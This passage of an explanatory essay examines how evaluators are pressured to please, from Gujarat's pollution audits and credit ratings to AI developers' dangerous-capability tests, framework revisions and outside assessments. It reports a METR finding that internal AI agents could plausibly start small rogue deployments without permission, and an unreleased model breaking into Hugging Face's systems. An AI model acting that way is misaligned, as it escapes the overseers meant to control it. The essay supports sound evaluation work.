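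Objections are easiest to address before the company fixes the trial's design. If a critic points out in January that the trial leaves out hard tickets, the company can add them. By April, addressing the same objection would take another two months of testing. But a critic who helped design a trial may be reluctant to attack it later. The company could file the critic's objections with the preregistration, including any that the managers rejected, and bring in a second critic when the results arrive.

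The company should also promise at the start to publish the critics' reports, or at least to send them to everyone who receives the evaluation. Otherwise it can hide a damaging review and look for a more favorable one, or edit the review before publishing it, as Evolv reportedly did with the test of its weapons scanners. A company may need to remove trade secrets, but someone other than its managers should decide what counts as one.

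### Adversarial collaboration

When academics disagree, one side usually publishes a critique, the other replies, and neither changes its mind. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted opponents to design a test together instead. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out a protocol for this and called it adversarial collaboration. In an *Erratum* (2001), they acknowledged that Latham, Erez and Locke had used a similar method in 1988.

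The opponents ask a colleague they both trust to be the arbiter. They agree on a first study, and each tells the arbiter which results would change their mind, at least somewhat, and how they would interpret results that went against them. The arbiter records the answers so that nobody can misremember them. Everyone accepts that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more. They work to deadlines and publish together, adding separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating, so neither side can prevent publication by withdrawing.

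Kahneman later used the method in a dispute about money and happiness. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported, from more than 450,000 survey responses, that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth analysed 1.7 million smartphone reports from 33,391 working Americans and found that happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) describes how the two sides resolved the conflict, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator.

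Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed that both studies had produced valid results and looked for an explanation that fitted both. They guessed that happiness did stop rising with income, but only for an unhappy minority. Before checking Killingsworth's data, they predicted that this would happen at about $100,000, adjusted for inflation. Among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people, happiness rose with income up to that point and then barely changed. It rose steadily for people in the middle, and for the happiest it rose faster above $100,000.

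Kahneman and Killingsworth had both made mistakes. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions to which most people gave the happiest possible answers, so their scale could separate degrees of unhappiness but not of happiness. A benchmark on which most AI systems get full marks has the same fault. Killingsworth had compared averages, which hid the different pattern among unhappy people. However, the collaboration was looser than the protocol. Killingsworth analysed his own data, and Deaton took no part, so he may not agree with the findings.

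The argument over private testing on Chatbot Arena would have suited this method. An arbiter who asked both sides to predict the result of one agreed test would probably have discovered early that LMArena was estimating only the effect of luck, while Singh and colleagues were also counting real differences between versions. The arbiter could then have measured the advantage from LMArena's records of private tests instead of relying on either side's simulations.

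### How adversarial review fails

Readers learn very little from the approval of a critic who approves almost every evaluation. They can ask how often the critic has objected and what the company changed as a result.

Other critics are too keen to find fault, perhaps because they work for a competitor or fear for their jobs. Their objections can still be right, and a reader doesn't have to trust them to check whether a trial left out hard tickets. A critic who always has one more objection is harder to deal with. It helps to ask critics beforehand what result would satisfy them, because a critic who can't name one has already decided, as some commissioners have.

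Some disputes stay open even when both sides behave well. Mellers and colleagues developed their protocol while working on one. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description, and worded the question so that nobody could take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean the two groups added together. Kahneman expected the error to persist even with the clearer wording.

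Mellers collected the data. In the first experiment, people estimated on average that 25 of the 100 were bank tellers. Others, who saw Hertwig's wording, estimated that 40 were both bank tellers and feminists, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed leaving out an extra question about high school teachers. The averages became 21 and 22, so the error disappeared. Kahneman proposed a third experiment with five extra items, and the error came back, with averages of 14 and 23.

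Each man's follow-up experiment favoured his own view, and each wrote his own interpretation. Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, repeated the work. It found the error with Linda but not with a second character, James, and found no support for Hertwig's explanation about wording. In FORRT's catalogue of replications, the entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* lists the outcome as mixed.

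Psychologists can wait 20 years for agreement, but a company deciding whether to cut jobs needs a rule for what happens if there is none by the deadline. Keeping the staff is a sensible default when a cut would be hard to reverse. But that default gives critics who oppose the cut a reason to prolong the argument, so the company and its staff might prefer to let the arbiter decide.

### Why evaluators learn to please

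Suppose a lenient report would bring an evaluator £80,000 in repeat business, and getting caught would cost it £400,000. Leniency pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20 per cent (80,000 ÷ 400,000). The chance may be higher than that if the evaluator invents a score, but it is close to zero if the evaluator chooses easy tasks, because that isn't fraud and few readers will notice.

If clients return to evaluators who give them good news, strict evaluators will gradually lose business, even if no evaluator thinks about any of this or ever changes a report to please a client. If an outside body assigns the evaluator at random, the £80,000 incentive disappears, because the client has no say in who gets the next job. A small chance of getting caught is then enough to make honesty more profitable, unless the client offers a bribe.

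### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced compulsory outside audits for plants with high pollution potential in 1996. Auditors had to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), which was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

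Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. Their experiment covered 473 plants, and they randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool. It averaged 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that other plants reported paying.
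- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks earned more.

The researchers also ordered re-checks at some plants under the old system. In these, 56 per cent of readings were within the legal limit, 29 percentage points fewer than the auditors had reported. For one air pollutant, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the re-checks, which suggests that auditors were making numbers up. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent.

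Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to 0.11. The worst polluters accounted for nearly all of the drop. They had the most to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator often threatened to close plants that emitted more than ten times the limit, or cut off their power, but seldom did this to plants only slightly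 over it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else may have changed at the same time. The changes probably also depend on each other. Auditors could have kept the higher fee and carried on inventing readings if there had been no re-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still have won them work without random assignment. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

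Gujarat extended the reform across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* adds that the scheme includes expert re-checks. The party being evaluated can therefore still pay, as long as it can't choose the evaluator or vary the fee. India's national rules of August 2025 also select auditors at random, but Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* notes that government officials' findings override the auditors' and that nobody has to publish the audits. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that independence also requires pooled payment, rotation of auditors and firm penalties for false reports.

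### Using the same remedy for AI

The auditors in Gujarat measured pollutants that the regulator had chosen, against limits set in law, and a second team could repeat the measurement. An AI evaluation can be partly checked the same way, by having another team run the same tickets through the same version of the model and compare the scores. But the scores will match even if all the tickets were routine. An honest, randomly assigned evaluator can still be answering a slanted question, so someone other than the interested party also has to choose the tasks and the metric.

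Someone must also have the power to impose the arrangement. The regulator could make plants accept auditors they had not chosen, but a company that orders an evaluation to justify its own purchase faces no such pressure. Buyers could instead put pressure on vendors, as when a group of American cities refuses to consider an AI product until its vendor has paid a flat fee into a shared fund, whose managers would choose the evaluator by lot. A union agreement could require something similar for evaluations used to justify job cuts.

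Independence can make evaluations slower and less flexible. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing in nine industries. They expect auditors chosen by the client to be lenient in order to be chosen again, but also to adapt more easily to demand than public bodies or auditors appointed through public tenders. Random assignment can also give an evaluator an unfamiliar system. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business.

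### Credit ratings

Like the plants in Gujarat, companies that borrow by selling bonds usually choose and pay the agency that rates how likely they are to repay. But there are only a few large rating agencies, and investors can compare their ratings with what later happens. An agency that flatters its clients risks making its ratings worthless, so it has a reason to be accurate that a little-known pollution auditor may not have.

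Duflo and colleagues cite evidence that payment still mattered. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A fixed difference in the agencies' methods would not explain this pattern, but companies that bring in more business might also be harder to rate.

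Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that produced ratings. Both teams worked for the same agency, so how close staff were to the sale may have mattered as well as who paid.

Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives evaluators better incentives when there are few of them. In related work in Gujarat, they found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But they think recent American history shows that reputation is not enough without a regulator. American reforms were also milder than Gujarat's. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to require payment upfront. This makes it harder for a borrower to pay only for a rating it likes, but the borrower still chooses the agency.

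Reputation should work best as a check on evaluators when outsiders can repeat the AI evaluation, such as a public benchmark score for a released model. It should be a much weaker check on a private trial at one company's support desk, because outsiders may never learn that the evaluator was wrong.

### Matching safeguards to distortions

Because Duflo and colleagues tested a package, the rows on assignment, fees and re-checks show what each part should do in principle.

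| Safeguard | Distortion it works against | What can get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Changing the metric or pass mark after seeing the results | A plan that was slanted from the start | Writing the plan and checking the report against it |
| Critic before the design is fixed | A slanted question, sample or comparator | Changes made during the trial | Some delay, and showing plans to an opponent |
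| Critic with the raw data afterwards | Omitted costs and overenthusiastic summaries | Tests the company never disclosed | The critic's time, and protecting private data |
| Adversarial collaboration | Each side running only the studies that suit it | Disagreement about what the results mean | Joint studies and an arbiter whom both sides trust |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Bribes and slanted instructions | Evaluators who must learn an unfamiliar system |
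| Flat fee from a central pool | Pay that depends on the result | Careless work, if nobody checks it | In Gujarat, nearly twice the usual price of an audit |
| Random re-checks | Invented or careless results | Accurate answers to a slanted question | In Gujarat, repeating a fifth of the readings |
| Duty to publish all results | Selective reporting | Tests run in secret | Possible loss of trade secrets |

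## Safety evaluations by developers who want to release

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities lets a developer release a model sooner and with fewer safeguards. It is also easier to get than a high score, because a developer can make a model look harmless just by testing it badly, whereas making it look good at coding requires at least some tasks that it does well.

### What a low score has to show

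Leading developers publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which they set capability thresholds and promise extra safeguards if a model reaches one. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the developer chooses tasks that stand in for it, such as finding the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. If the model does badly, the developer concludes that it is below the threshold and does not need the extra safeguards.

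That conclusion follows only if a model with the ability would have done well on the test. In the earlier example, a test with weak elicitation detected a dangerous ability in 40 per cent of the models that had it, so finding nothing lowered the probability that a model had the ability only from 50 to 38 per cent. A developer can estimate the detection rate by running the test on a model that it knows has the ability, but there may be no such model for the newest abilities.

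The number of attempts can decide the result. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into computer systems. It sets 50 tasks, allows one attempt at each, and will add safeguards if the model solves half of them. The model has a 10 per cent chance of solving any task on any attempt, so it scores about 10 per cent, far below the mark. But an attacker can try more than once. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

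*1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65*

If the developer had allowed ten attempts at each task and counted it as solved if any succeeded, the same model would have scored about 65 per cent and crossed the threshold. Seven attempts would have been enough to cross it, with a score of about 52 per cent.

This assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that always solves the same five of the 50 tasks and never solves the others also scores 10 per cent on one attempt, but more attempts will not raise its score. Extra attempts also help an attacker less when failures are hard to recognise. A hacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked and try again, whereas a novice with a faulty recipe for a pathogen may never learn what went wrong.

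### Weak elicitation

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for giving models only one attempt at tasks that test whether AI can do AI research. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten. Google DeepMind also allowed one attempt at first, and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this ability. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

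Anthropic tested its Sonnet 3.6 model on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and got a score of 0.21. METR had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. The next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test, so the gap between the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic noted, perhaps with good reason, that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain why. Stein-Perlman calls such examples cherry-picked, because developers disclose too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show how much elicitation can matter, but not how often developers do it poorly.

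*Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR has found the same pattern on some other tasks. It argues that a claim about a model's ability is really a claim about a test set-up unless it describes the elicitation.

Computing budgets matter as much as the number of attempts. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated how long a hacking task could be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a model's success rate fell below 80 per cent. For the best models, that length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget per task increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the most worrying. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

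Newer models also gained more from the extra budget than older ones. A developer that keeps the same budget for each new model may therefore think it is being consistent while its test misses more and more.

A developer can have an innocent reason for using a small budget. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain required twice as much extra budget as the last. But the developer can show whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. If it was, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A low score is much more convincing if it had levelled off, as scores did on a healthcare benchmark.

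A developer can more easily promise to elicit a model's capabilities well than show that it has done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer half marks for a commitment to "avoid underestimating model capabilities" by adjusting prompts, adding tools and training the model further. The developer had not shown that these efforts would match those of a real attacker.

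### Testing against a deadline

Evaluators can also miss an ability because they run out of time. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One of them said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

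Both articles rely on the same newspaper report. A shorter testing period also doesn't prove that the tests were worse, since software can now do in days what once took people months. But some tests are hard to speed up. To find out whether a model helps novices, an evaluator has to recruit some and watch them work with and without it.

A deadline also affects how a company responds to a bad result. If a model gets a worrying score two days before its announced launch, the company can either accept an embarrassing delay or look for faults in the test. It may well find some, because most tests have faults. It doesn't have the same reason to look for faults when the score is reassuring, so it will mostly correct errors that made the model look dangerous.

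### Deciding what the score means

A developer that has not said in advance what score would worry it can decide after seeing the score. Stein-Perlman found this problem in reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and OpenAI described the remaining test as close to saturated, meaning scores were too near the maximum to be informative. OpenAI still placed its models just below its "high" threshold, without explaining what result would have put them above it.

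Google DeepMind ruled out dangerous biological and chemical abilities in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the only scores it shared came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than an earlier model at attacking three simulated networks. The earlier model had already succeeded on two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic concluded that it lacked dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic had also said that one biology benchmark was too saturated to rule anything out for Sonnet 3.7, but in its next report it listed its new models as below that benchmark's threshold and did not mention its earlier judgment.

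None of this shows that the models were dangerous or that anyone moved a pass mark to fit a result. But outsiders who never saw a pass mark can't check whether anyone moved it.

A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to argue that the model could not automate AI research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45.

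Anthropic told staff in the survey's opening lines that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and in the table with the key question it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 participants still gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

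All five may have misread the question, but the other 11 could have misread it too. Anthropic did not follow up with those 11, so the process could only lower the number of worrying answers. One of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a negative answer. METR dropped the objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

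METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use before release. A developer using the same survey for the next model would also have to decide without that evidence, and this time its conclusion might be wrong.

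*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's account of the model, argues that if a model aces every test for an ability, the developer should either presume that the model has it or admit that it needed better tests. A saturated test is a good reason to look for other evidence, but not to disregard the high score, which may be the first sign that the model has crossed the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic concedes several objections in its August 2026 report but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

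Better reporting would let outsiders judge more of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard developed with 23 experts, includes a three-page template for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Some details are too dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose showing those to a confidential panel. If a developer can't share the evidence even in confidence, their proposal would bar papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, from using it to support a claim that a model is below a threshold.

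### Changing the framework

A safety framework is somewhat like a preregistration, because the developer commits to thresholds and responses before it has the model's results. Both are most useful if readers can see when they change.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often someone who read only a developer's own account of a revision to its safety framework, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn that a given commitment had materially changed, and in which direction. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of 12 developers' frameworks and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, from seven of the developers, one commitment at a time. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, what happens when a model crosses it, or the strength of a promise.

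For eight of the pairs, the developer had published such an account. These contained 392 material changes:

| Type of change | Number | Not fully announced | Not announced at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 130 (70%) | 61 (33%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) | 16 (30%) |
| Newly added | 151 | 94 (62%) | 41 (27%) |
| All | 392 | 252 (64%) | 118 (30%) |

The third column includes changes that the developer mentioned only vaguely, for instance by naming a group of commitments without saying whether they had become stricter. Developers were more likely to be vague about weakened commitments than about strengthened ones. But they left out both kinds of change entirely at almost the same rate, which suggests that they were vague about bad news more than they concealed it.

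Across all 12 pairs, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to about 48 per cent if the 173 new commitments are included. Zhu also left out four revisions for which Anthropic had published a marked-up copy showing every edit, and reported a fifth separately, so the 64 per cent figure excludes some of the most openly documented revisions. Anthropic did not publish such a copy for its largest revision, which made 86 material changes.

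Language models did much of the coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, but the overall pattern held when different models did the coding. Zhu makes no claim about motive, and changelog writers may simply describe the changes they care about most.

Some individual changes matter more than the percentages. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI progress, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates". A doubling would clearly have counted under the first wording, but under the second the company can decide what counts as substantial once it knows how fast its progress has been. OpenAI added a footnote saying that models derived from one below its "high" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures,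 and its 12-item changelog did not mention the footnote.

OpenAI announced a more controversial change in the same revision. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". Experts disagreed about the new policy, but they were able to debate it because OpenAI had announced it.

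Revising a framework can also be responsible. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after it found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for hacking. The timing looks bad, because a company should not redefine a threshold just as its model reaches it. But OpenAI also had a good reason to revise its rules, because another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Readers need to compare both versions to tell whether the new rules are stricter.

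### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for the government, which published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the executive summary, which is reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*.

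Nimrods had flown for over 30 years, and the people working on the safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left 40 per cent of its listed hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many it had left that way. One was the risk of fire from a hot-air duct, which later ignited the fuel on XV230. The Ministry of Defence team took over the remaining hazards and classed this one as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

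Haddon-Cave described cost cutting and reorganisation at the ministry, but the Nimrod safety case failed because its writers already believed the aircraft was safe, not because anyone had ordered a favourable answer. A developer can make the same mistake if it assumes a new AI model is safe because earlier models caused no catastrophe. The developer has even less excuse, because the Nimrod had a long record, while a new model may be able to do things that earlier ones could not.

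In a speech about the Nimrod case, Haddon-Cave (2017) criticised a culture of "paper safety" and repeated his recommendation to rename safety cases "risk cases". The change of task matters more than the new name. An evaluator asked to show that a model is safe will collect low scores. If asked instead how the model could be dangerous, the evaluator will have to list the abilities that nobody tested. As with the Nimrod's open hazards, readers may learn more from the length of that list, and from what the developer did about each item, than from the evaluation's conclusion.

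### Developers that held models back

Safety evaluations do not always produce the results developers would prefer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have acknowledged that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities.

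These companies accepted an inconclusive test as a reason for caution, rather than treating a low score as proof of safety. But once a developer concedes that a model may be dangerous, its case for release depends on showing that its filters block harmful answers and that nobody can steal the model. The developer then has a reason to test its filters and security leniently.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI, after its own evaluations, "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra. It said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. A developer that only wanted permission to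 release could have run weaker tests or kept quiet about the results.

Axios also reported that OpenAI was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company's own evaluations of Astra prompted this, so a worrying test result can lead a developer to pause some work before release.

These cases rule out the idea that developers run safety evaluations only for show. They can't show how often a weak test let a dangerous model through, because a developer whose test missed the danger would have had nothing to announce. Developers also have selfish reasons for caution. A model that can break into other companies' systems can expose its maker to lawsuits, and may be able to break into its maker's systems too.

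### Reasons to overstate danger

A developer can also gain by making a model sound more dangerous than it is. Calling a model too dangerous to release suggests that it is very powerful, which may impress customers and investors and encourage rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, some people suspected a sales pitch. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves.

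Some outsiders could assess Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) then compiled the public evidence, separating finding software weaknesses from exploiting them because Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

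Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks of exploiting weaknesses into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had pointed out that the two models had similar scores. Several of those scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners, and others came from benchmarks on which both models were near the maximum. A developer that wanted its model to look safe could likewise report scores from a weaker early version or from benchmarks on which models are already near the maximum.

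The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded among 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people were searching much harder than before. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the danger was not just hype, although the model's main advantages in this area may have been that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which vulnerabilities mattered.

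Epoch AI examined whether Anthropic's claims were true, not why Anthropic made them, but a developer's possible motive still affects how far to trust its warning. Results that go against a sponsor's interest usually deserve extra weight, but a warning that also advertises the product may not go against the developer's interest. Withholding the product from most customers is more persuasive than a warning alone because it costs the developer money. For Mythos Preview, the most useful missing evidence was a comparison with an older model searching the same software on the same budget.

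## Outside assessment of frontier models

An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to want a particular score, but can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Gujarat's regulator could require plants to admit auditors they had not chosen, and any competent auditor could measure the same pollutants. By contrast, few organisations can judge whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon, and they can't safely publish their questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the specialist non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI.

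### What developers allow at present

Developers usually choose their assessors and negotiate a confidential contract with each one. According to Brundage and colleagues, most assessors get the same access as ordinary customers, and only a few see a model early or in more depth. Developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Some developers don't name their assessors.

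METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a more generous arrangement. METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models, read their raw reasoning and see confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which confidential facts to disclose, and then published its own conclusions. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

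METR also described the weaknesses of the arrangement. Until a company had approved the disclosures, it could withdraw without any public announcement. It could also have confidential details removed, and METR told readers about the removals only if it thought the details were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment.

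Letting a company withdraw without public notice is more serious than leaving out a weak claim, which is ordinary caution, because it allows selective reporting. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth left after seeing its private report. METR could solve this by naming the participants before the assessment starts.

METR relies mainly on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. Money therefore does not explain why it offered these terms. METR writes that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the assessment and smaller decisions. Paying evaluators from another source would not remove this pressure as long as developers can refuse them access.

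Secrecy also makes it harder for an evaluator's own colleagues to check its work. METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames (METR, 2026). This protects the developer, but a colleague who would make a good critic may not know which company METR is assessing.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Evaluators can resist some of this pressure by agreeing on terms. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, RAND and the research lab Transluce, formed the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a launch event at which they would release a standard for independent evaluations, called AEF-1. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, explains how it applies the standard:

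- **Access.** SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to find out what an attacker could do after getting past them. If it had too little access, it tells readers.
- **Pay.** It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts funding that depends on the results. It discloses who paid.
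- **Method.** Its own staff choose the methods and control the analysis.
- **Publication.** Developers see the report first and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable.

Even if an evaluator's pay cannot depend on results, a developer can still hire a different evaluator next time. The conditions would be more effective if every qualified evaluator refused to work without them. The shortage of evaluators could help, because a developer that rejected the conditions would have few alternatives.

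The same shortage makes it difficult to have every evaluator with a personal stake step aside (recusal), because many experts own shares in AI developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let shareholders do other audit work if they disclose their holdings. A recent employee could do a narrow technical task. This keeps scarce experts available, though the lead auditor may have to rely on the judgement of someone with a conflict of interest.

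Readers also need to know the terms of each assessment. *Audit Cards* (2025) provides a template for reporting how an evaluator was selected and paid, what conflicts of interest it had, and how much access, time and computing power it received.

### Repeating a test or designing another

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes two ways for outsiders to check a safety claim. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine the developer's own work, and may rerun its tests, review its methods or check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. In a robustness assessment, they use different methods from the developer's, which can include trying to get past the model's safeguards. Developers also hire outsiders for extra expertise or staff, but this does not necessarily provide an independent view of the result.

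Rerunning a test can reproduce its faults. If a developer allowed a model only one attempt at each hacking task, an assessor who repeated the test would get the same low score. An assessor free to allow more attempts could find a much higher score, and someone reviewing the method could point out the problem without running any tests.

Repeating a test is still useful if the developer made a scoring mistake or published its luckiest run. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on surprising results and results close to a threshold. It also notes that reviews of methods help most when they come early enough for the developer to improve the test.

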